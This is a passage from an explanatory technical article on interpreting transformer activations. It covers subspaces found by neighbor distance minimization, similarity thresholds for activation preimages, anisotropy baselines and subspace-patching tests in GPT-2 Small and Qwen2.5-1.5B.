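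The formula also explains why the readings agreed. For a given c, D is smallest when s = c, where it equals √(1 − c²). Any activation within 0.4 of the query must therefore have a cosine similarity of at least 0.917 with it, so it also belongs to the cosine preimage. This means the inputs in the smaller, distance-based set have every property that all inputs in the cosine preimage share.

The explanation by dimension has another weakness. Each attention head in GPT-2 Small works with 64 numbers internally, so its 768-entry output can vary in at most 64 dimensions. The character-counting model also has 64 dimensions, but a threshold of 0.1 was enough there. A more likely explanation is that ordinary English sentences differ in many small ways, such as the wording or the objects given, and each difference moves the activation a little.

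Cosine distance still makes sense for these heads if the length of the output reflects only how strongly a head copies a name. Otherwise, the choice between cosine and Euclidean distance matters. An activation pointing in the same direction as the query must be between 0.6 and 1.4 times the query's length to fall within a Euclidean threshold of 0.4, while a cosine threshold places no limit on length.

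In an experiment with GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters, Huang and colleagues kept cosine distance but raised the threshold to 0.25, a similarity of 0.75. They did this partly to get enough examples to read, because the decoder often produced too few varied matches at 0.1. They could not tell whether close matches were rare or the decoder was failing to find them. The looser threshold makes the readings coarser, as they note.

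### Digits at the plus sign

The addition model has two layers with four attention heads each. Huang and colleagues trained it on sums such as 362 + 405 = 767, written one character at a time, and it answered 98% of new sums correctly. They read its activations using normalized Euclidean distance with ε = 0.1.

One query came from the residual stream after the first layer, at the plus sign in 982 + 347. Because the model attends only to the current and earlier tokens, this activation depends only on the first number. The closest matches came from sums beginning with 986, 985, 989 and 987, all at a distance of 0.000 to three decimals. Sums beginning with 890 and 891 came next, at 0.003. Someone who looked only at these nearest neighbors would conclude that the activation encodes the first two digits.

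Slightly further away, the pattern disappears. The sample includes 013 and 180 at a distance of 0.005, 402 and 140 at 0.007, and 791 at 0.008. Huang and colleagues compared all possible activations at this place and found that no two are more than 0.0184 apart. At any threshold of 0.0184 or more, the preimage therefore contains every input, and the inputs share nothing except being sums.

Replacing the activation at the plus sign with its average over the test set removed these tiny differences but barely changed the predicted probabilities for the answer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, stayed below 0.000001 for every digit. The nearest neighbors had revealed a real pattern, but it has practically no effect on the answer because attention heads at the equals sign take the digits directly from the positions where they occur.

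Switching to cosine similarity would not help here. Activations this close to each other have similarities of at least 0.9998, so all of them pass even the strictest threshold Huang and Hahn used, and ranking them would still put 986 near the top. Subtracting the average activation first can remove a misleading constant part, but it might make things worse here. It would leave only the tiny differences, which cosine similarity would treat like any other vectors because it ignores length. A search with a threshold of 0.85 could then return mostly numbers with similar first digits, without showing how little the activation varies. The lengths are therefore worth checking too.

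### From exact digits to a sum

At places that the model does use, the threshold determines how detailed the reading is. In one example, Huang and colleagues took the query activation of a second-layer attention head in the sum 920 + 878 = 1798, after the model had read the first digit of the answer. The table shows their matches in order of increasing distance from the query.

| Matches up to a distance of about | What the two numbers share with the query | Example |
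|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Hundreds digits 9 and 8, tens digits 2 and 7, in either order | 874 + 927 |
| 0.13 | Hundreds digits 9 and 8, tens digits that add up to 9 | 966 + 831 |
| 0.4 | Hundreds digits that add up to about 17, tens digits that add up to about 9 | 834 + 977 |

At the usual threshold of 0.1, the reading is that the head encodes the two hundreds digits exactly but only the sum of the tens digits. This distinction is useful for the task because a carry from the ones column also changes the hundreds column when the tens digits add up to 9. Huang and colleagues found that activations encoded the tens digits only as a sum in just these cases. In other cases, heads generally kept the two digits distinct.

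They argue that readings at different thresholds don't conflict and differ only in their level of detail. This is true in the sense that a preimage with a larger threshold contains every preimage with a smaller one, so any property shared by all its members also holds for the smaller sets. Widening the threshold can therefore remove details from a reading but can't contradict it. But the level of detail can matter a great deal. At the plus sign, "the first two digits" and "nothing" are readings of the same activation at different thresholds, and only one of them is a good description of what the model uses.

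A fixed threshold can also exclude some of the matches that form a pattern. For a first-layer head in the sum 550 + 737, the nearest matches had 5 and 7 as their hundreds digits, in that order. Sums with those digits reversed appeared at a distance of 0.009, sums with 5 and 6 at 0.073, and sums with 5 and 8 at 0.102. All the matches up to 0.146 had at least one 5, and the next match was at 0.383. A reader who applied ε = 0.1 would miss the sums with 5 and 8 and conclude that the head encodes a 5 together with either a 6 or a 7. A threshold inside one of the gaps between matches, such as 0.05 or 0.2, gives a cleaner reading.

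Huang and colleagues look at how the distances are spread, form an idea of what the activation encodes, and then choose a threshold that summarizes it. They may adjust the threshold if the result doesn't fit into a plausible algorithm. This is reasonable, but a researcher who expects to find a particular algorithm could keep adjusting the threshold until the results fit it.

Later tests on the model guard against this. Huang and colleagues used their readings to draw diagrams of how each digit travels through the network to the answer. They tested the diagrams by replacing the outputs of attention heads with outputs from other sums. No head they had left out of a diagram accounted for more than 5.92% of the total effect in any test. The readings also explained the model's mistakes. They showed no reliable route for a carry from the ones column to reach the first digit of the answer. This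 gap should matter only when the tens digits add up to 9, and all the mistakes were on such sums. The model still got about 80% of these sums right, so it does get some information about the ones column, but not consistently.

One advantage of using the same threshold throughout a network is that it shows when a component makes a distinction clearer. In the character-counting model, the activation before the first MLP block did not clearly separate inputs with three copies of a character from inputs with four, so the preimage of an input with three copies contained both kinds. After the block, only inputs with three copies were within 0.1, and those with four were much further away.

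### Testing whether the decoder missed inputs

Numbers from 100 to 999 allow only 810,000 different sums, few enough to check them all. Huang and colleagues picked eight query activations at random and, for each one, calculated every sum's distance from the query and the probability that the decoder would generate it. A very low probability for a very close sum would have meant that the decoder was likely to miss a sum it should generate.

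The decoder had a reasonable chance of generating each sum inside the preimages, though sums near the edge were sometimes unlikely at the normal temperature without noise. Raising the temperature or adding noise reduced the difference between these sums and the rest. The decoder also generated many distant sums, but the distance check removes them.

This is convincing for the addition model, though eight activations is a small sample. It is less convincing for GPT-2 Small, where nobody can list all the inputs and the decoder was less accurate. For that model, researchers can instead look for counterexamples by writing inputs that lack the supposed shared property and measuring whether they fall outside the preimage. In all of Huang and colleagues' tests, these inputs fell outside it.

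One of these tests, again in the addition model, involved a first-layer head that attended almost entirely to a single tens digit, an 8. All the generated sums had an 8 in one tens place, and the other tens digit was always at least 4, even though the head hardly attended to it. The decoder might have missed sums with smaller digits in that place, so Huang and colleagues wrote some and found that their distances were large. A smaller digit would have changed how the head spread its attention, so its near-total attention to the 8 also carries information about the other digit.

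### What a threshold of 0.85 excludes by chance

Searching a database avoids a decoder's blind spots, but with more than a million stored activations, some might pass the threshold by chance. How many depends on the number of dimensions, m. Suppose all directions are equally likely.

In one dimension there are only two directions, the same as the query or opposite to it, so half of all vectors pass any positive threshold. In two dimensions, a threshold of 0.85 allows angles up to 31.8° on either side of the query, which covers 63.6° of 360°, or 18%. In three dimensions, the directions that pass form a cap covering (1 − 0.85)/2, or 7.5%, of a sphere's surface.

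For higher dimensions, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives a general formula for the probability that the similarity is above t or below −t. A search counts only positive similarities, so the result has to be halved:

P(cos > t) = ½ · I₁₋ₜ²((m − 1)/2, ½)

Here I, with subscript 1 − t², is the regularized incomplete beta function, which statistics software can calculate. The last column of the table applies the probabilities to a database of 1,178,970 activations, the size of Huang and Hahn's.

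| Dimensions | Share of random directions with a similarity above 0.85 | Expected number of chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | about 589,000 |
| 2 | 18% | about 208,000 |
| 3 | 7.5% | about 88,000 |
| 8 | 0.19% | about 2,200 |
| 16 | 8 in a million | about 9 |
| 32 | 2 in 10 billion | about 0.0002 |

The share falls so fast because a random vector spreads its length over all the dimensions, leaving little along any one direction. In m dimensions, cosine similarities between random directions average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√m. For 32 dimensions this is about 0.18, so a similarity of 0.85 is almost five standard deviations above the average.

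If directions in a 32-dimensional subspace were uniform, even a single match at 0.85 would be very unlikely to be luck. In a subspace with only two or three dimensions, a threshold of 0.85 would exclude very little. The chance of a lucky match therefore depends on how many dimensions the activations occupy. If the activations in a 32-dimensional subspace all lie close to a three-dimensional part of it, the third row of the table is a better guide than the last.

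### Comparing a similarity with those that occur in practice

Real activations in language models tend to concentrate in a narrow cone, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine similarity. This property, called anisotropy, makes a fixed threshold unreliable. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) argues that anisotropy is not necessarily a defect and may partly reflect the structure of syntax.

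Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles. In GPT-2, the average was 0.640 after the eleventh layer and 0.885 after the twelfth. If the directions were uniformly distributed in 768 dimensions, the similarities would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.036. The average pair of unrelated tokens in the last layer would therefore pass a threshold of 0.85.

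Three of the 768 entries accounted for 97% of that average in the last layer and also determined most of the differences between pairs. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed these entries and recalculated the similarities, the new values explained only 23% of the variance in the old ones. So a search using the full vector would return largely different neighbors from a search using the other 765 entries. Switching to Euclidean distance would not solve this, because it had the same problem.

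Timkey and van Schijndel set individual entries to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The few entries that dominated the similarities did not have a correspondingly large effect on the predictions. To correct for this mismatch, they standardized each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The similarities then agreed better with people's judgments of how similar words are.

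High baselines are also common in newer models. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) treats raw cosine similarities in models for code as unreliable for this reason, and measures each layer's baseline from 10,000 random pairs of code samples. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found average similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. It corrects for this by subtracting μ, the average similarity of unrelated pairs in the same model and layer, and dividing the result by 1 − μ. If μ is 0.90, a raw similarity of 0.95 becomes 0.5, and 0.85 becomes −0.5, which means the two questions are less similar than an average unrelated pair.

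All these figures are for full activations, and a single subspace may have a much higher or lower baseline. An easy way to measure the baseline is to draw random pairs of activations from the subspace and calculate their similarities. If one pair in 100,000 is above 0.85, a typical query in a database of Huang and Hahn's size will have about twelve matches, which may well share something specific. If half of all pairs are above 0.85, a typical preimage contains half the database and is little help in interpreting the query. Measuring how similar the stored activations are to the query itself is also useful, since some queries lie in much denser regions than others.

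## One token read in four subspaces of GPT-2 Small

Huang and Hahn's main example for GPT-2 Small is the word "a" in the phrase "copyrighted work under a different licence". They took the residual stream at "a" after the fifth layer and searched each of its eleven blocks separately. Four of these searches found different properties of the word and its surroundings.

### How training finds the subspaces

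The blocks come from neighbor distance minimization (NDM). Suppose three features lie in a horizontal plane and two more lie on the vertical axis, and each activation is the sum of one feature from each group. Seen from directly above, the activations fall on three lines, so most have a close neighbor. Seen from the side, the two groups mix and the activations cover a whole plane, so the nearest neighbor is usually farther away. Distances are shortest when the division keeps each group in its own block.

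In a real model, NDM looks for the rotation R that minimizes

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾),  with RᵀR = I

Here ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is the part of activation n that falls in block s after the rotation, and n* is the activation closest to it in that block. An activation can have a different nearest neighbor in each block. For example, the nearest neighbor of an "a" may be another "a" in one block and a different word at the same position in the next.

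Huang and Hahn connect short distances with independent blocks through the total correlation of the blocks X₁ to X_S, which measures how much information they share:

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Rotating the space doesn't change the last term, the entropy of the whole vector, so lowering the entropies of the separate blocks also lowers C. A standard estimate of entropy averages the logarithms of nearest-neighbor distances, so shorter distances should lower C too. The argument is only approximate, because NDM minimizes the distances themselves rather than their logarithms. Adding the logarithm didn't help in early experiments.

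Training for GPT-2 Small began with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each. After the first 20,000 steps, the algorithm paused every 8,000 steps to estimate the mutual information between each pair of blocks. Mutual information measures how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about the other. The algorithm divided each estimate by the pair's total number of dimensions and merged pairs that scored above 0.04, a few at a time. Training ended when no pair scored above 0.04. It took about two hours on one H100 chip and left 11 blocks after the fifth and seventh layers, 12 after the ninth and 13 after the tenth.

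Merging starts with blocks of 32 dimensions and only joins them, so no block can be smaller than that. A variable with few possible values, such as sentiment, may need only a few dimensions, and it then has to share a block with something else. Huang and Hahn think such variables are likely and leave finer divisions to future work.

Before choosing Euclidean distance for training, Huang and Hahn compared it with cosine similarity in six settings, using a patching score explained below. Cosine scored 0.01 higher in one setting, the same in another and lower in the remaining four. The largest gap was in the best setting, where cosine scored 0.65 and Euclidean distance 0.71.

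### Four properties of one word

The general text in the activation database comes from MiniPile, a small, varied text collection. This text supplies nearly all the activations because the artificial prompts are only one sentence long.

The table shows what the matches for "a" share in four of the eleven subspaces, and what the matches for other queries share there.

| Subspace | Dimensions | Matches for "a" share | Matches for other queries share |
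|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | 96 | The word "a" | "under", "different" or "licence", whichever word the query was |
| Previous token | 64 | The previous word "under" | "a" for the query "different", and "different" for the query "licence" |
| Position | 32 | A position near 118 | Positions near 117, 119, 384 and 565 |
| Topic | 32 | Licences and permission | Software development, medical and physical processes, or online announcements |

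GPT-2 starts its computation at each position by adding a vector for the token to a vector for the position, so information about both is present from the beginning. Finding them in separate subspaces is mainly a check that NDM works. Finding the previous word and the topic is more informative, because attention heads must have brought that information in from other positions.

The topic labels are also less precise than the other labels. For two neighbors of "a" in the same phrase, Huang and Hahn describe the shared topic as software licences in one case and software development in the other. As they point out, these topics are close, but someone else might have named them differently. Readers would find it much harder to disagree about whether every match is the word "under".

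Huang and Hahn report that the current-token subspace always encoded the current token in the queries they checked, and the other three subspaces were consistent too. They don't give the number of queries or the share that fitted the description, so "consistent" is their overall judgment, not a measured rate. They also published an online tool for trying other queries.

### Subspaces that hold more than one kind of thing

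The other seven subspaces after the fifth layer fit the idea of one variable per subspace less well. Four of them encode the last word or two, as the current-token subspace does, but with different levels of detail. For the word "John", the matches in one subspace were first names in texts with several names, while in another they were all "John". These four and the current-token subspace take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, so two-thirds of the space encodes the most recent words in five overlapping ways. NDM reduces the information shared between subspaces, but it has not removed it here.

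In one of these subspaces, the reading depended on the phrase. In "for a while", the matches at "for" and at "a" shared only the current word, but the matches at "while" shared all three words. The result held when Huang and Hahn looked at more matches and tried other thresholds. They conclude that this subspace encodes the current unit of meaning, which is sometimes a word and sometimes a common phrase, and suggest that the model may regroup its tokens internally. The explanation is plausible, but few results could count against it if a unit can be any stretch of words that the matches happen to share.

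A 64-dimensional subspace is a clearer exception. When the query was a fairly uncommon word that had already occurred in the text, such as "water" in a passage that repeats it several times, the matches were different words that had also occurred earlier in their own texts. When the query was "above" or the fragment "ac", the matches were the same token as the query. Huang and Hahn checked that "ac" had not occurred earlier in its text.

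They offer two explanations. The first is that the subspace may signal repetition when it occurs and the current token otherwise. The repetition signal could help induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern by copying B after "A B … A". The second is that NDM did not separate two variables properly. This happens in toy models, where the right answer is known. With 160 or 400 features, training sometimes got stuck and left a block that mixed several groups of features. The preimages alone cannot distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same matches.

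Repetition was also hard to spot, because the earlier occurrence may be hundreds of words back. To help, Huang and Hahn calculated how much each token in a matching text contributed to the text's similarity with the query. They scaled the text's initial vectors from a tenth of their strength to full strength in ten steps, and at each step measured how sensitive the similarity was to each token. They warn that the scores tend to overweight the most recent token, so a reader who relies on them could miss the distant repetition they are meant to reveal.

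The last two subspaces after the fifth layer had no clear reading. After the tenth layer, four of the thirteen subspaces had none. Five of the others encoded recent words, often over a longer stretch of text than after the fifth layer. The remaining four encoded, respectively, position, topic, a token copied by induction heads, and something like the grammatical role of the current word.

### Thresholds changed after looking

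Huang and Hahn print about three dozen different preimages, most with a threshold of 0.85. They lowered the threshold for five of them because 0.85 returned too few matches. They used 0.75 for the current-token reading of "licence" and 0.7 for the other four, which were the previous-token reading of "under", one query about a year, and two queries in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Being free to choose the threshold would be most damaging if they had kept lowering it until the matches fitted an expected pattern. The reason they give is less worrying because it concerns the number of matches, which can be counted before anyone reads them. Chance matches are not much of a concern either, because all five queries are in subspaces with at least 64 dimensions, where randomly spread directions almost never reach a cosine similarity of 0.7.

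The lower threshold makes the readings less complete because, as calculated earlier, a match at 0.7 can contain an unrelated component as strong as the one it shares with the query. The shortage of matches at 0.85 is a sign that the query contains more than the label describes. For "licence", Huang and Hahn suspect that the subspace encodes something besides the current token. In the query about a year, the matches shared the number 79, but four artificial prompts with that number were not very close to the query, which came from ordinary text, so something else in the context seems to have affected the activation. "Current token" and "year" accurately describe what the matches share, but not the whole activation.

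The choice of similarity threshold can determine how a subspace is interpreted, even if that threshold is kept fixed. In the subspace that sometimes signals repetition, the matches for "above" share the current token only when they are limited to similarities over 0.85. Reporting matches at several thresholds would show whether a label holds over a wide range of thresholds or only at one.

The analyst has at least as much freedom in choosing examples as in choosing the threshold. For a subspace after the seventh layer, Huang and Hahn deliberately picked two queries in which induction heads had copied a token. They report that in many other cases the matches were more about the current token, and that in many more there were too few matches to interpret. The two examples show that the subspace can hold a copied token, but not how often it does.

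A stronger test would fix the threshold in advance. One person would look at half of the matches and name the property they share, and another would use that name to pick the other half out from among random texts. Huang and Hahn did not run this test. Their main check on the readings was subspace patching, which requires neither a similarity threshold nor a person's description of the matches.

### Patching the previous token

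The test of the previous-token subspace again uses indirect object identification. According to Wang and colleagues, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in several steps.

1. At each word, a head in the fifth layer records what the previous word was. The word "and" is marked as following "Mary", and "went" as following "John".
2. At the second "John", induction heads look for a word that follows an earlier "John". They find "went" and pass on the position of the name before it.
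3. At the end of the sentence, later heads use this position to avoid John and copy the other name.

Huang and Hahn replaced one block of the residual stream at the tokens "and" and "went" with that block's value from a sentence in which Mary and John swapped places. If the block holds the previous word, "and" should now look as if it followed "John". The induction heads should then pass on Mary's position, and the model should avoid predicting "Mary".

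They measured the effect as the average drop, over 1,000 sentences, in the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Patching the previous-token subspace lowered this difference by 3.60, while the next largest effect was 0.03. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, measured an average difference of about 3.5 on sentences of this type, which makes the correct name about 33 times as likely as the other. If the difference was similar in the patching test, changing 64 of the 768 dimensions removed the whole preference for the correct name.

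Matches from ordinary text suggested that this subspace encodes the previous word, and patching showed that later layers use it for that information. This agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, this is the only one of the four readings of "a" that was tested by patching. The readings of the current token, the position and the topic after the fifth layer are based only on preimages.

Preimages suggest that the subspace with the large patching effect in the earlier test with starting years is not specific to years. In ordinary text, its preimages also included matches that shared the word piece "ant", or a mixture of "activities" and "performance". Huang and Hahn conclude that the subspace holds whatever token the induction heads have copied, including the year. Preimages can therefore show functions of a subspace that patching on a single task does not.

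### Measuring how concentrated the effects are

Each of the five patching tests targets a place where earlier heads have finished writing a piece of information and later heads have not yet used it. Patching too early would let a later head overwrite the change, and patching too late would not affect heads that had already read the original information.

To summarize each test in one number, Huang and Hahn use the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With S subspaces and an effect Δᵢ for each,

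G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ)

G ranges from 0, when all subspaces have the same effect, to 1 − 1/S, when only one has any effect. For eleven subspaces the maximum is 0.91, and the previous-token test scored 0.89.

Scores in the middle are harder to interpret. Huang and Hahn chose 0.6 as their threshold after looking at a few actual distributions, and count any G above it as good, meaning that one subspace has most of the effect. If k of the S subspaces share the effect equally and the rest have none, G is 1 − k/S, so an even split over four of eleven subspaces scores 0.64. The year test scored only a little higher, at 0.72, although one subspace had more than five times the effect of any other.

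The best alternative in the comparison grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder by direction and turned each group into a subspace. The table gives the Gini coefficients of the measured effects.

| Information changed | Residual stream after | NDM | Sparse autoencoder groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous word | Fifth layer | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Whether the repeated name came first or second | Seventh layer | 0.71 | 0.61 |
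| The same order, at the end of the sentence | Ninth layer | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| The repeated name itself, at the end of the sentence | Ninth layer | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Last two digits of the starting year | Tenth layer | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The two methods are about equal on these figures, averaging 0.69 for NDM and 0.68 for the alternative. The published averages of 0.71 and 0.56 also include two corrected versions of each score. The first divides each subspace's effect by its number of dimensions, because a very large subspace will contain most things and can score well without separating anything. With this correction, NDM averages 0.71 and the alternative 0.42. The second divides the effect by the variance in the subspace, because a few dimensions that held most of the variance would also look important for everything. With this correction, NDM averages 0.74 and the alternative 0.59.

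NDM's lead therefore comes almost entirely from the corrections. They are reasonable, because a subspace is useful to a reader only if it excludes most other information. For example, another version of NDM began with the whole space and split it repeatedly, and it put the starting year in a block of 162 dimensions. Patching that block lowered the probability of valid years by 40.7 points, and no other block had an effect above 2.8. The raw Gini coefficient was 0.78, better than ordinary NDM's, but the score per dimension was only 0.55 because the block was large.

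Simpler divisions did much worse. Blocks based on principal component analysis, which orders directions by variance, averaged 0.38 at best. Random rotations and the model's original coordinates both averaged 0.21.

Huang and Hahn tried 24 settings, whose average patching scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, and they read and reported the highest-scoring division. Picking the best of 24 inflates the result a little, but it doesn't explain the lead over the other methods, because 22 of the 24 settings scored above 0.56, the sparse autoencoder's best score across many settings.

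The training text made a bigger difference. With OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's original training data, the best two settings scored 0.61 and 0.60, down from 0.71. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile worked better because it is more diverse. The subspaces depend partly on the texts used to find them, and text closer to GPT-2's training data gave a less clean division.

### Can patching create the effect it measures?

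Makelov and colleagues showed that patching a subspace can change the output in the expected way even when the model does not normally use that subspace. This happens when the patched direction combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Activations vary along the disconnected direction, but this variation doesn't affect later layers. Activations don't vary along the dormant direction, but changing them along it would affect later layers. When the original and patched-in activations differ along the disconnected direction, the patch adds part of that difference along the dormant one.

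Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output y through three hidden values:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the input to the output, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is zero for every input. Suppose the input is 1, so h = (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the value from input 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) and gives h = (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5, even though the patch leaves h₃ unchanged.

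Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in the ninth layer's MLP block to reverse the model's choice of name, although Wang and colleagues had found that this block hardly contributes to the task. Patching the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the block's output. Patching the whole MLP activation increased the preference by 8%. They found a direction with an even larger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't be evidence of anything the block had learned. The problem also appeared when they used a 100-dimensional subspace instead of a single direction.

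Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations normally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may also have a disconnected part. In the small network, when they remove the disconnected part of the direction of h₃, the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5. The one direction that carries the signal would then count as an illusion by the standard of Makelov and colleagues.

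This calculation depends on the length of the remaining vector, which is shorter than the length-1 vector normally used to patch along a direction. Rescaling it to length 1 gives 5 again. Wu and colleagues state that this correction would strengthen their case, but in their own example it removes the difference. The direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same treatment, because the output depends on only one direction in the hidden space. The small network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

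Wu and colleagues make a better point about the size of the effect in GPT-2. The trained MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so one that shifts the preference by almost half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. Atticus Geiger, who helped write Wu and colleagues' reply, also coauthored the conference version of the paper it criticizes (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

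Huang and Hahn give three reasons why their own tests should be safe, the most important being that NDM looks for subspaces that share little information, not for subspaces with a large patching effect. In the problematic case, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 and the perpendicular direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 both depend on h₁, so the value along one can be inferred from the value along the other. NDM would separate h₁ from h₂. Using patching scores to choose among 24 settings weakens this argument slightly, but choosing among finished divisions leaves far less room for such effects than training a direction to change the output.

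They also patched the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. Everything that earlier layers pass on at a position goes through it, so information can't bypass the patch there. When Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in the residual stream after the ninth layer, patching it reduced the model's preference by 140.7%, so the model then preferred the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the most relevant later heads ignore, and it was 123.6% when they patched the whole residual stream. These similar results suggest that the direction carries the information.

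Finally, Huang and Hahn point to their preimages. This reason is weak on its own, because activations also vary with the property along a disconnected direction, so the preimages there could look just as convincing. For the previous-token subspace, the first two reasons are enough to make a patching artifact unlikely.

### Recalled facts in Qwen2.5-1.5B

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 28-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. Because no one had traced its computations in as much detail as those of GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used prompts that contradict what the model learned in training. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later gives the model "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in" to complete. The model can copy "Literature" from the text or recall "Physics" from training. On 552 such prompts, it gave the answer in the text about 60%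 of the time.

Huang and Hahn took the activations for patching from two altered prompts. One prompt replaces both mentions of the laureate with a made-up name, so the model has nothing to recall. The other replaces only the first mention, which breaks the connection between the laureate and the false statement, so the model should rely on memory. They patched one subspace at a time in the twelfth layer's residual stream, at every token position.

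With activations from the prompts that leave nothing to recall, patching a single 256-dimensional subspace made the model choose the answer in the text every time, as did patching the whole residual stream. With activations from the other altered prompts, patching this subspace did not change how often the model gave the recalled answer. Patching a 64-dimensional subspace had the opposite pattern of effects, changing only the model's use of the text. In blocks from random rotations, principal component analysis or the original coordinates, the two effects tended to occur together. The researchers found similar separate subspaces in Gemma-2-2B, a model from Google.

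They then read the two subspaces that mattered most for recalled facts. They searched a database of true statements about pairs of laureates and 2,000 MiniPile texts. In the 256-dimensional subspace, a query from an incomplete name matched other first names or partial names. Once the name was complete enough to identify the person, the matches were people in the same field, such as economists. This subspace seems to hold the information the model has about the name it is currently processing.

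The other subspace seems to hold the field of the last person the model recognized. At "Kenneth", which is not enough to identify anyone, the matches shared "Literature", the field of the previous laureate. The prompts name each laureate's field, but the model more likely recalled "Literature" than copied it from the text. "Nobel" and "Prize" also carried this kind of information, even though they come before the field in these sentences, and the patching result also supports recall.

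Huang and Hahn suggest that MLP blocks retrieve the fact and write it to the subspace for the current name, and that attention heads then copy it to later words, but they have not tested this. They also caution that the patching results don't prove that the subspaces contain the facts themselves. A made-up name changes the person's identity as well as the available facts. A subspace that held only the identity could therefore have the same effect if later layers used it to look up the answer.

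The readings are less clear than those in GPT-2 Small. The 256-dimensional subspace needed a threshold of 0.7 to return enough matches, so it probably encodes other things too, and some queries in the other subspace had no clear reading. Huang and Hahn think better training might separate the remaining information.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a different family of methods for dividing the activations of vision models into multidimensional subspaces. They report that most concepts in those models span more than one dimension, so a method that assigns each concept a single direction would miss part of their structure.

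## Subspaces where almost every activation points the same way

Two of the eleven subspaces that NDM found after GPT-2 Small's fifth layer, the 32-dimensional subspaces 9 and 10, had no clear reading. In subspace 9, Huang and Hahn measured the cosine similarity between one activation and all the others and found that almost all of them point in a similar direction. The preimage of nearly any query there is therefore close to the whole database, more than a million tokens from unrelated texts with nothing in common except that GPT-2 processed them.

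Activations in the subspace differ mainly in length, because most of their variance lies along the shared direction. In the examples that Huang and Hahn print, the length varies between about 10 and 50, but it reaches about 2,000 at the end-of-sequence token, a special token that separates texts. It is almost always small when the current token is in the middle of a word that GPT-2 splits into several tokens. If the shared direction is a single feature, something must determine how strong it is, but Huang and Hahn are not confident about what that is. The subspace might track word boundaries, or something else that happens to be low in the middle of a word.

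Many activations in subspace 10 share a direction, but less consistently than in subspace 9. Huang and Hahn list both subspaces under "No clear conclusion" and recommend studying them further.

### An empty reading in a subspace the model uses

After the ninth layer, NDM found another subspace with the same pattern, including the very long activation at the end-of-sequence token. It is also numbered 9, but only by coincidence, since each layer has its own rotation matrix. For this subspace, we can compare the empty preimage with a patching result. At the last word of sentences about Mary and John, Huang and Hahn replaced one subspace at a time with its value from a sentence in which the two names came in the opposite order. Patching this subspace lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 2.31. The next largest effects were 0.78, in a subspace with three times as many dimensions,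 and 0.30. If the original preference was about 3.5, as Makelov and colleagues measured on similar sentences, changing 32 of the 768 dimensions removed about two-thirds of it.

So the subspace carries information about which name came first, and later layers use it, although its preimages show nothing. Since the directions hardly differ, the patch must have changed either the length or the small part of the activation that deviates from the shared direction. That part can still matter, because an activation of length 50 with a similarity of 0.95 to the shared direction has a perpendicular part of length about 16, which is longer than some entire activations in the fifth-layer subspace. Huang and Hahn did not test whether the length or the deviation carries the signal.

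They suggest that the subspace may hold a general signal to ignore certain parts of the context, and that avoiding the repeated name is one use of this signal. This would explain why the subspace is so hard to read, because texts in which the model should ignore something may have nothing visible in common.

One of Huang and Hahn's corrections also makes this subspace look less important. Dividing each patching effect by the variance in its subspace lowers the concentration score for this test from 0.63 to 0.38, the lowest of NDM's fifteen scores. This is probably because the very long activations at the end-of-sequence token give the subspace a large variance, so the correction shrinks the effect that matters most.

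Four of the thirteen subspaces after the tenth layer remained unexplained, compared with two of eleven after the fifth. All six have 32 dimensions, the smallest size NDM allowed. The unexplained subspaces make up 8% of the space after the fifth layer and 17% after the tenth. Huang and Hahn report the pattern of subspace 9 in only one of the four later ones, so shared directions can't be the whole explanation. They also mention that the rotation matrix may need more training, that meaningful subspaces may not be exactly perpendicular, or that the model may use abstract variables that are hard to recognize from inputs.

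The unexplained subspaces also tend to share little information with the others, so they are less likely to contain only leftovers from the readable ones.

### Why layer normalization does not remove length

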